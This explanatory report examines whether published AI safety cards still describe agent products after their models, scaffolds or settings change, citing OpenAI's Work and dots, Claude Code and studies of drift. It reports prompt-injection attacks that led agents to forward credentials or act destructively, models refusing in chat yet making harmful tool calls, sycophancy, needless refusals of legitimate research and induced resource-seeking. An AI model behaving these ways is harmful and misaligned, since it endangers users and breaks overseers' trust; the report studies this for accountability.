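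Work has other protections. Users control which sites it can visit, the model never receives their passwords, and Work prompts them to confirm steps such as payments. It may also still require supervision on a few sites. Better models and monitors may have made constant supervision unnecessary, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it might reconsider Watch Mode for roughly that reason. But readers would need test results to judge whether the change was justified, and no system card for Work was found.

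On the same day, OpenAI also introduced tasks that start when an email arrives in Gmail, someone posts in a Slack channel or a GitHub pull request changes. These tasks give attackers a more direct route than planting instructions on a web page, which an agent may never visit. An attacker who emails a user with an email-triggered task may be able to start the agent and supply the text it reads first. OpenAI says that actions requiring approval pause until the user reviews them, which should limit the damage. The July 2025 card can't show how well that works because it describes another product and an older model.

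### The retirement of Atlas

Atlas was OpenAI's web browser, with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI announced its retirement on the day Work launched and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026. Users had a month to save their data.

OpenAI said it was moving Atlas's agent abilities into ChatGPT and Codex. Users now get these abilities on the web or a phone through a cloud browser in Work, on the desktop through the app's built-in browser, and in Chrome through an extension that lets ChatGPT operate there. On 31 August OpenAI added support for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

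These forms may carry different risks. A cloud browser starts with only the logins the user has given it. An extension works in the user's own browser, where they may already be signed in to their bank, email and employer's systems. In its notice, OpenAI explained how to export passwords and bookmarks from Atlas but did not compare the safeguards in the new browsers with those in Atlas.

### Dots

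On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and the user gives it a goal, connects apps and decides what it may do on its own. OpenAI said at launch that dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which makes them easier to match to a model than Work. A general card for Astra would still cover only the model, and no product card for dots was found.

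In 2025 OpenAI kept memory off in ChatGPT agent because of prompt injection. Dots, by contrast, have memory, and since 28 October they have shared it with a texting feature that lets a dot contact its user first. OpenAI says it did extensive penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) on that feature, using its own models and outside security firms, but the announcement gave no results.

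Astra came with an extra safeguard. According to the 3 September release note, OpenAI monitors for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions and may pause or stop the conversation so the user can review it. The safeguard probably covers dots too, since they run on Astra, but the dots announcement doesn't mention it.

The underlying model may also have changed. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Its help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, lists both for Work and Codex but doesn't mention dots.

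### One app, several models

By August 2026 the ChatGPT app had three main products: Chat for conversation, Work for longer tasks and Codex for programming. OpenAI updates each product's models on a separate schedule. The names Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna distinguish models within a generation. Luna is the fastest and cheapest in the GPT-5.6 family.

| Date in 2026 | Chat | Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
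| 6 August | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro; GPT-5.6 Luna to become the default for Free and Go | No change |
| 22 September | No change | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | No change | GPT-6.1 Sol, starting with Pro users |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol for paid plans; GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go from the next day | No change |
| 26 October | No change | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| From 17 November | GPT-6.2 for most thinking levels | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

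The August update is the hardest to match to a card. OpenAI gave Chat an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, with more reliable facts and more focused answers, but kept the name and did not change Work or Codex. The same app therefore apparently used two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. A card for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would need a snapshot identifier for readers to tell which version it described.

#### Defaults

The default model depends on the user's subscription and sometimes on factors that are harder to see. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to Work, it said that some Plus and Pro users might see it in the default settings instead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Two people with the same subscription could therefore get different models without changing any settings.

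OpenAI's own pages also conflict on which model free users get. The release note of 7 October lists GPT-6 Luna, but the help page on models, which OpenAI updated after GPT-6.2 came out, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. The help page may be out of date, or the rollout may have stalled. Free users can't tell from these two pages which card covers their model.

Some Chat users can select the alias "Latest" in the model picker. According to OpenAI, it leads to GPT-6.2 in the new picker, while the older picker moved the same selection to GPT-6. People who chose GPT-5.6 Sol by name stay on GPT-5.6. Choosing a model by name gives users more control over which generation they get, but the August update shows that the name doesn't fix the exact version.

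#### Automatic switching

ChatGPT can also change models without the user choosing to. On 14 September OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from its fast setting to a slower one for harder questions, but it kept the right to switch for safety purposes. In its note on the change, OpenAI did not say what triggers a safety switch or which model takes over.

For example, in 2025 OpenAI used a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. On 3 October 2025 it announced that an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled these parts just as well, and that it would route them there instead. Safety switching can help the user, but it also means that the model selected in the menu may not be the one that answers the most sensitive questions. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active if they asked.

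Usage limits can also change which model a user gets. In Chat, someone on the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the medium level. Work and Codex have separate allowances. Some fallback models don't appear in the picker. GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, was one of them.

In Voice, the GPT-Live model that talks to the user has been able since September to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. Users can also ask Work by voice to operate a browser. GPT-Live can mishear a request and Astra can do the reasoning behind the answer, so neither model's card alone would cover the whole exchange.

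Finally, a model's behavior can change even when the user keeps the same setting. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally reduced a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February and then explained what had happened. For those 25 days, users who chose Extended got less thinking time than before, although the model's name stayed the same. Whether this affected safety is unknown, but a reasoning model's test results may depend on how long it reasons.

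### What one card can cover when users choose the model

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI made ten named models available in Work, counting the three in the GPT-5.6 family. Not every plan had all of them, but a single card called "ChatGPT Work" could still refer to several quite different systems.

The safety documentation could describe the default model. That would help users who never open the model menu, if they all had the same default, but it would tell users who choose another model very little.

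It could instead describe only the most capable model, assuming that the others pose less risk. That assumption is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI argued similarly when it gave o3 Operator the same ratings as o3. But it doesn't hold for prompt injection, because a weaker model may be more vulnerable. Newer models aren't always more resistant either, as ChatGPT agent's results showed.

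A third option is to report results for every model. Ten models and three kinds of browser make thirty combinations, not counting different thinking levels. OpenAI could probably automate much of this testing, and many of the results would be similar. But the card would be long, and it would be out of date at the next release.

Readers need two documents. The model's card should describe its refusals and dangerous capabilities, provided readers know which version answered. A product document should describe the safeguards that stay in place whichever model the user chooses, such as blocked websites, injection monitors and confirmation rules. Readers also need some evidence that the model and the safeguards work together.

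The search found no OpenAI safety report on Work as a complete product. The latest report it found on a complete general-purpose browser agent is the ChatGPT agent card of July 2025. Parts of that card remain useful as background because they explain why confirmations and restrictions matter, and Work also uses confirmations. The card's figures, however, apply to a model that OpenAI has since replaced and to safeguards that it may have changed.

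How often ChatGPT asks for confirmation now also depends on the user's settings. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether it asks every time before using a connected app, only before making changes, or only before making important changes. In September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to health data so that ChatGPT can use the data without asking each time, unless the action is sensitive. OpenAI said more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen this setting, so the change may be what most people want. But a confirmation rate from 2025 can't show how often a user will see a request under these settings.

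Changes to the scaffold can matter as much as a new model. On 16 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro in Chat to use tools better and run several agents in parallel on parts of one task. The name stayed the same, so a reader would naturally consult the same card, even though several agents working together can fail in different ways from one model acting alone.

### Codex and the agents from Anthropic and Google

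Coding agents and other companies' products raise the same questions. The entries for Anthropic's and Google's products have no label because "none found" would require a search of those companies' cards, which has not been done.

| Product | How the model changes | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex the default for cloud tasks in September 2025 and released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Later models include general ones such as GPT-6 Sol. The desktop app keeps a model that the user selected manually. | Addendum for GPT-5-Codex and a separate card for GPT-5.3-Codex. None found that tests the GPT-6 models in Codex. |
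| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Users can pick a model by alias or by full name. Because `opus` doesn't lead to the same model everywhere, the right model card can depend on the cloud provider. | Not classified |
| Claude's browser extension (Anthropic) | The extension lets Claude read pages and click in the user's own browser. Its safety depends on the selected model, on Anthropic's filters and on the sites where the user is signed in. A card would need to test these together. | Not classified |
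| Gemini Deep Research (Google) | Google launched this research agent in December 2024 on Gemini 1.5 Pro and has since moved it to newer models under the same name. As with OpenAI's deep research, a card for the new model would need to test long web research to cover the product. | Not classified |
| Jules (Google) | Jules works on a copy of a user's code in the cloud. Google opened it to the public in May 2025 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests of the model's coding skill would not show whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in a repository. | Not classified |

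Codex had better documentation while OpenAI trained separate models for it, because a new Codex model gave OpenAI an obvious reason to publish a card or an addendum. The reason became less obvious in March 2026, when OpenAI built the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex into the general model GPT-5.4. A card for a general model has to cover conversation, research, computer use and programming, so it may contain little about any one product.

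## How much safety behaviour changes when the model changes

When OpenAI put o3 into Operator, it repeated some tests and relied on older documents for the rest. For later products such as ChatGPT Work, readers have at most a card for the model and must work out what it implies about the product. Both approaches rest on what could be called the inheritance argument: the new model has its own card and the product's safeguards haven't changed, so the model's card and the old product card together describe the new system, and the developer doesn't need to write another product card.

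There are good reasons not to repeat every safety test when a product changes its model. A blocked website stays blocked whichever model tries to open it. Developers test a new model extensively before release, and many of those tests would probably give much the same result inside a product. Repeating them for every product takes time that safety researchers could spend looking for new problems. Successive models from one company also tend to be trained similarly, so it is natural to expect similar behaviour.

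Some research supports that expectation. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared refusals across model families and generations and found they varied less within a family than between families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from Meta, needless refusals on a test of hateful language rose from 6.6 to 8.6 percent, and compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12 percent. The paper concludes that one model snapshot is reasonably representative of other models with the same kind of safety training.

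*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides similar evidence for agents. In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent depending on the model, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability. This suggests that a product's safety behaviour should change less when it moves to the next model from the same company than when it moves to a competitor's.

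Besides similar models, the inheritance argument requires the new model's test results to hold once it has tools and runs inside the product's scaffold. It also requires the old safeguards to work as well with the new model as they did with its predecessor.

### The same tests on successive versions

Between March and June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became less likely to answer sensitive questions, while GPT-3.5 became slightly more likely to. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June snapshots of both models on 100 sensitive questions that a model should decline. GPT-4 answered 21 percent of them in March and 5 percent in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2 to 8 percent, a difference of only six questions. With a popular jailbreak added to the same questions, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78 to 31 percent, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly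 all of them in both months.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple agent that searched Wikipedia. They kept the agent's prompts the same and changed only the model snapshot. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent, and GPT-3.5's fell by almost 9 points. In one example, the March snapshot of GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the agent's software couldn't read. A safeguard that depends on reading the model's output could presumably break in the same way.

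The paper became famous for a different result, that GPT-4 had apparently become much worse at telling whether a number is prime. Many people concluded that the model was deteriorating. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but nothing showed a loss of capability. The first version of the test used only prime numbers. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "not prime", so neither was really doing the arithmetic.

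Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 percent. This may be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, because they had deliberately left out numbers with small factors, which are easy to spot as non-prime. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

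The objection is a good one about capability, but it gives little support to the inheritance argument, because a refusal rate measures behaviour. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, a later stage of training that is cheap enough for developers to repeat regularly. A card's behavioural results are therefore the most likely to change.

#### Later models

More recent studies also find both stability and sudden change. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 prompts about biological research to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. It found no statistical difference between 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7, however, refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. The extra refusals were of legitimate research questions, and Opus 4.7 was no better at catching harmful ones. The inheritance argument would therefore have held for the first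 change of model but not the second, and nobody could have predicted this from the version numbers.

The direction of change isn't predictable either. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight models that handle both images and text, and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that resistance to automated attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that the point release Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by models, cites earlier work in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen models didn't consistently make them harder to attack.

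A model's safety behaviour can also change a lot while its name stays the same. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models try to persuade people of harmful things. Google twice changed the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that its API offered while the test was in design, and the paper covers three versions. In categories such as physical violence, the newest version tried to persuade about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. This was an improvement, but a card with the older figures would have been badly wrong about the model people were using.

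The largest reversal was in OpenAI's alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`. In August 2025 the SpiralBench benchmark had an AI play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded the model's responses. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the same alias with 14 of the same opening prompts and found more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar margin.

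GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two rounds, so a flaw in the method is less likely to explain the reversal. But 14 conversations are a small sample, another AI model graded them, and Kirgis and colleagues took the August results from the earlier benchmark instead of running that round themselves. The result is still strong evidence that something changed, but these limitations make the size of the change less certain.

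#### What an average can hide

A model's overall score can stay the same even when its behaviour changes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on subtly harmful medical or financial advice. The models became more inclined to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, because the shift was concentrated in a few of them.

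Kaplan also found that reasoning could hide the change. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, behaved normally with reasoning on, even after training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it behaved worse as the share of harmful advice increased. A card that reports results for one reasoning setting may therefore be a poor guide to a product that uses another.

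How much this matters for agents is uncertain. A few hundred tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) were enough to hide most of the drift, so a product's behaviour might change little if its reasoning is cut from "high" to "medium" but could change a lot if reasoning is turned off. Kaplan also used small models and caused the drift on purpose, whereas a developer that updates a commercial model is usually trying to improve it.

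### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Even if the new model's card is accurate and covers the right snapshot, the refusal rate it reports may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in an agent. A model might refuse to explain how to get at patient records, then fetch them when given a tool to do so. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studied cases where a model declines a request in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks when given prompts that people had rewritten, although it refused the same requests in chat.

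Two further experiments suggest that this problem isn't rare. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how five models responded in chat with how they used tools. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, models made unsafe tool calls for up to 66 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), about a third of the harmful search calls that open models made came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. The model had sent the search before it declined, so someone who read only the refusal would have thought the safeguard had worked.

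Measuring the gap between chat and tool safety once isn't enough to support the inheritance argument, because the gap may change with later models. *Before Retrieval Begins* found that training a model to refuse in text also reduced harmful tool calls in some models, but the same recipe didn't transfer cleanly to others. Kaplan describes a result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then did well on chat tests but kept misbehaving in agent tasks. So a new model that refuses more in chat than the old one isn't necessarily safer with tools.

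Developers can close part of this gap by testing models with tools and reporting the results in model cards, and some do. OpenAI wrote some of the refusal tests in its Operator documents specifically for agents. If a card's refusal results come only from chat, they don't show whether the model also refuses when it acts as an agent.

### Changing the model or the scaffold

To find out whether the model or the scaffold matters more, researchers can hold one fixed and change the other. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer with access to their files and email. In each of its 120 scenarios, the agent comes across a malicious instruction while doing ordinary office work. The instruction is in a web page, an email from a trusted sender or a skill file, which tells the agent how to carry out a procedure.

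They ran five models in OpenClaw, changing nothing but the model. They also ran one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two other scaffolds. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in some of these combinations:

| Model | Scaffold | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
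| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

Changing the model moved the overall rate by up to 35 points, while changing the scaffold moved it by at most 8.6. With 120 scenarios, 8.6 points is about ten scenarios, so chance could explain much of the scaffold effect. Chance is much less likely to explain the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

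Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login credentials or carried out a destructive action in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60 percent of the relevant cases. A statement in Sonnet's product card that the agent doesn't forward credentials would have become false as soon as the developer switched to GPT-5.1, even if nothing else in the product changed.

The results for NemoClaw should worry anyone who relies on a list of safeguards. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with added network restrictions and file isolation, yet attacks succeeded slightly more often in it than in plain OpenClaw. The difference may be noise, but some attacks worked by getting false information into a document the user had asked for, which network restrictions can do little to prevent.

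Wei and colleagues compared models from different companies, which probably exaggerates how much safety behaviour changes when a developer moves to its own next model. *INFUSE* (2026) provides a closer comparison. In its tests, prompt injections succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5, 12.6 percent against GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent against the small GPT-5-Nano. The success rate roughly halved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but it still varied about threefold across one company's models. The smallest model may have done best partly because it was less able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

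#### When the scaffold changes

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the most careful experiment on scaffolds, gives the inheritance argument some support. It tested six models directly and in three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 responses for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In two of the scaffolds, the combined safety score changed by less than one percentage point, which is within the two-point margin Gringras had decided in advance to count as equivalent.

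The third scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines their answers. It lowered the combined score by 7.3 points. Much of the drop may be a test artifact, because splitting the questions removed the answer options from multiple-choice items.

The effects on some individual models were much larger than the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer that had tested the scaffold with Llama 4 would have concluded that it made the product safer, but the scaffold would have had the opposite effect after a switch to Opus.

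The experiment is limited evidence about agents because Gringras measured answers to questions. The results don't show, for example, whether an agent in these scaffolds would send money to the wrong person. He also used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, though the map-reduce finding held up when he excluded that model.

The layers around a model can also make it safer. OpenAI says `chatgpt-4o-latest` gave developers the model that ran in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the app behaved somewhat worse than the API. If OpenAI's description is right, the app made the earlier model look better and GPT-5 look worse.

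#### Why old attacks are a poor test

Testing a new model only with the attacks used on the old one takes little effort, but the results could be very misleading. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 browsing tasks, first with fixed injections and then with attacks that an automated search revised for up to 64 attempts.

The fixed injections succeeded on 4 percent of tasks or fewer for every agent. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 was at 2.1 percent. Adaptive attacks reversed the order of these two, succeeding on 65 percent of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 31 percent against Sonnet 5. Against the other five agents, they succeeded on 79 to 95 percent.

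Attackers don't always get 64 tries, and many of the successful attacks only changed what the agent told the user. Attacks that tried to change something in an application succeeded 29 percent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 8 percent against Sonnet 5. Still, a developer that used fixed injections to choose between the two models would have picked the weaker one. The same problem affects the injection scenarios that OpenAI reused for o3 Operator.

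### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

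OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results. It noticed the problem over the weekend from early usage and users' complaints, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

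The inheritance argument holds only if the developer's tests of a new model catch what matters. In this case, the tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The update could pass them and still be bad for a vulnerable person who asked for advice. Such a fault might be more serious in an agent, which could make an impulsive purchase as well as encourage it. But ChatGPT was mainly a chatbot at the time, so the episode doesn't show how a sycophantic agent would behave.

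OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the GPT-4o update it later rolled back, and that its release notes had too little detail. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, but it describes its safety testing in system cards only for "big new launches". After the rollback, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates too.

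### Claude Code in spring 2026

A year later, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. None of them altered the model itself:

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how hard the model thinks | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Users found the product less intelligent |
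| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction in the system prompt to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code, with a 3 percent drop on one test |

Anthropic explained the lower thinking default in a message inside the product. The bug, however, was a silent update, and even Anthropic didn't know it had altered the model's behaviour. The API was unaffected, so an outsider who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

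The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for a while, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. The company found the 3 percent drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. InfoQ (2026) reported that some employees were also using different builds from those the public used.

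Users played a large part in finding the faults. Anthropic credited people who sent feedback or posted examples it could reproduce. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with more than 234,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account fits the symptoms she described but doesn't confirm all of her claims.

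These were quality faults. Anthropic reported no effect on refusals or on resistance to prompt injection, but it published no tests that would rule one out. An agent that edits files before reading them could do damage without an attacker, so quality and safety are harder to separate for agents than for chatbots.

Anthropic also said that it adjusts Claude Code before every model release because each model behaves a little differently. It shipped the instruction to write less on the same day as Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and the instruction also made the older Opus 4.6 worse. If other developers work in a similar way, the scaffold often changes along with the model, and the inheritance argument's condition that everything else stays the same may rarely hold.

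### Which statements survive a model swap

The evidence supports a limited version of the inheritance argument. Statements about what the product's code enforces mostly still hold after the model changes, but those about how the model behaves need new tests, preferably with the product's own tools.

| Statement in the old product card | After a model swap |
|---|---|
| The product blocks certain websites or limits network access | Still true if the developer has kept the same controls |
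| The model refuses harmful requests in chat | The new model's card can replace the figure if it covers the right version |
| The agent refuses harmful tasks when it has tools | Needs new tests with tools |
| The agent resists prompt injection | Needs new tests, with attacks adapted to the new model |
| The agent asks before important steps | Needs new tests unless the control code triggers the question |
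| The monitor catches most attacks | Needs a check on the new model's normal work and on new attacks |
| The product poses a low risk of severe misuse | Needs new tests if the model is more capable or has different tools |

The case for new tests is strongest for prompt injection and harmful tool use, where several independent studies found large differences between models. It is weaker for confirmations, because OpenAI's published rates for both versions of Operator and for ChatGPT agent stayed within a few points of each other. This suggests that the behaviour can carry over when a developer trains for it each time. But those figures all come from one company, and none of the independent studies above measured confirmations.

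There is even less evidence about monitors, since OpenAI published no new results for Operator's monitors after changing the model. An independent experiment would attack two models in the same commercial agent with its monitors and confirmations running, but none of the studies above did this. Wei and colleagues came closest, but they used open-source scaffolds with default settings, so their results don't show how much of the 35-point difference between models would remain with a commercial product's defences in place.

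A developer could run this comparison more easily than anyone else, and wouldn't have to repeat every test in the old card. Kaplan reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points with only 30 to 35 underlying questions for each kind of behaviour, most of them asked in six different wordings. He also compared each model with itself to see how much the results varied when nothing had changed. OpenAI didn't report such a comparison for Operator.

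## Whether a published evaluation can be traced to the running system

New tests help readers only if readers can match the results to the system they are using. To do that, they need the developer to name a fixed snapshot in the card, the service to report which snapshot answered a request, and some way to confirm that the two are the same model. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a chain of custody, the term for the record police keep of who has held a piece of evidence.

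Suppose a hospital wants to build a booking agent on a commercial model, and the model's card reports that prompt injections succeed 2 percent of the time. An engineer could compare the snapshot identifier in the card with the one the API returns with each response. If they match, the 2 percent figure probably applies to the hospital's model. If the card gives only a family name such as "GPT-5", she can't tell whether the figure comes from the hospital's version or an earlier one.

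Even when the card and the identifier match exactly, she is relying on the developer's word, because the developer supplies both. That is probably good enough most of the time, but an honest developer can be wrong about its own product, as Anthropic was when a bug changed Claude Code's behaviour without the company knowing.

### Where the chain breaks for GPT-5

GPT-5 is a useful test case because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. Its system card is forty pages long and gives safety scores by category for several variants, but OpenAI doesn't link the card's variant labels, such as `gpt-5-thinking`, to the dated API snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

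The date in the API name is GPT-5's launch date, so an auditor could reasonably guess that the snapshot is one of the tested models. She would still have to guess which one, and whether OpenAI changed anything between the tests and the launch. Such a change is plausible, since ChatGPT agent apparently changed partway through outside testing.

Even if OpenAI added the dated name to the card, the auditor would have no proof that the evaluation covers the running system. The API returns whatever identifier OpenAI assigns, and nothing public shows that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones OpenAI tested.

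OpenAI's usage policies cause a further problem because they apply to the whole service rather than to a particular model version. A refusal rate depends on what the developer thinks the model should refuse, so the same rate can mean something different after the policy changes. Readers can't tell which edition of the policy applied to the tested model.

Anthropic comes closer to making its published evaluations traceable to the running system. It states in the Opus 4.7 card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and its recent model identifiers are fixed. However, Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the maximum is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures may not describe the model customers use.

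### The Silent Updates Scorecard

To find out how common these gaps are, Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosting services, which run models from several developers for paying customers.

The scorecard has 29 questions for developers, worth up to 37 points. They cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. Another four questions are for hosting services.

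One person scored all the companies from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked that the evidence justified each score and that similar evidence had received similar scores, but did not independently rescore the companies. Where every company got zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result, which was wise because the zeros are the study's most striking findings.

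Developers averaged 44.4 percent, from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The totals mix many kinds of disclosure, including how much notice a company gives before it retires a model. The individual answers show more clearly where a reader gets stuck:

| What the scorecard looked for | Developers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
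| New safety evaluations on major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Documented identifiers that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| The snapshot currently behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A usage policy for a specific model version | 0 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |

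Most of these developers test their models and publish the numbers, but don't attach them to anything a customer can look up. This is more hopeful than a lack of testing would be, because adding an identifier to a card takes far less work than running an evaluation.

The six developers that re-evaluate on major releases deserve some credit, but many updates don't count as major. OpenAI, one of the six, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 without a system card.

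The most relevant result for agent products is that none of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclose which snapshot it runs on. People use ChatGPT Work and similar agents through an app, so they have no API response to inspect. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit for a label such as "Claude Sonnet 4", because a family name can cover more than one snapshot. This strict standard is reasonable, since GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have had two versions.

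Changelogs only partly fill the gap. Eight of the nine developers publish one, mostly to record new models and prices, and only two flag changes that bear on safety. A minority describe changes in the behaviour of an existing version, though the paper gives the number as "four of nine" in the text and 3/9 in the score printed beside it.

Abraham and Bucknall credited only Mistral with including chatbot updates in its developer changelog. OpenAI's `chat-latest` entries arguably do the same, but the four described earlier date from May to August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall consulted many of their sources in May, so some of these entries may have appeared after they checked.

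### Ten releases under one name

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` through its API since May 2024. The company's release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months. When DeepSeek released V2.5, for example, it kept the names `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` so that customers' existing software would continue to work, but pointed both to the new model.

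A company that has built an agent on `deepseek-chat` can get a newer model without changing its code. But two months after testing the agent for prompt injection, the company may be running a different model, with the same model name in its settings and the same test report on file.

DeepSeek disclosed these changes in its release notes, so customers could have followed them. But they would have had few published safety results to compare. An outdated card is a problem only if it was useful when published, and DeepSeek scored zero on all seven of the scorecard's questions about safety evaluations, including the one about numerical results.

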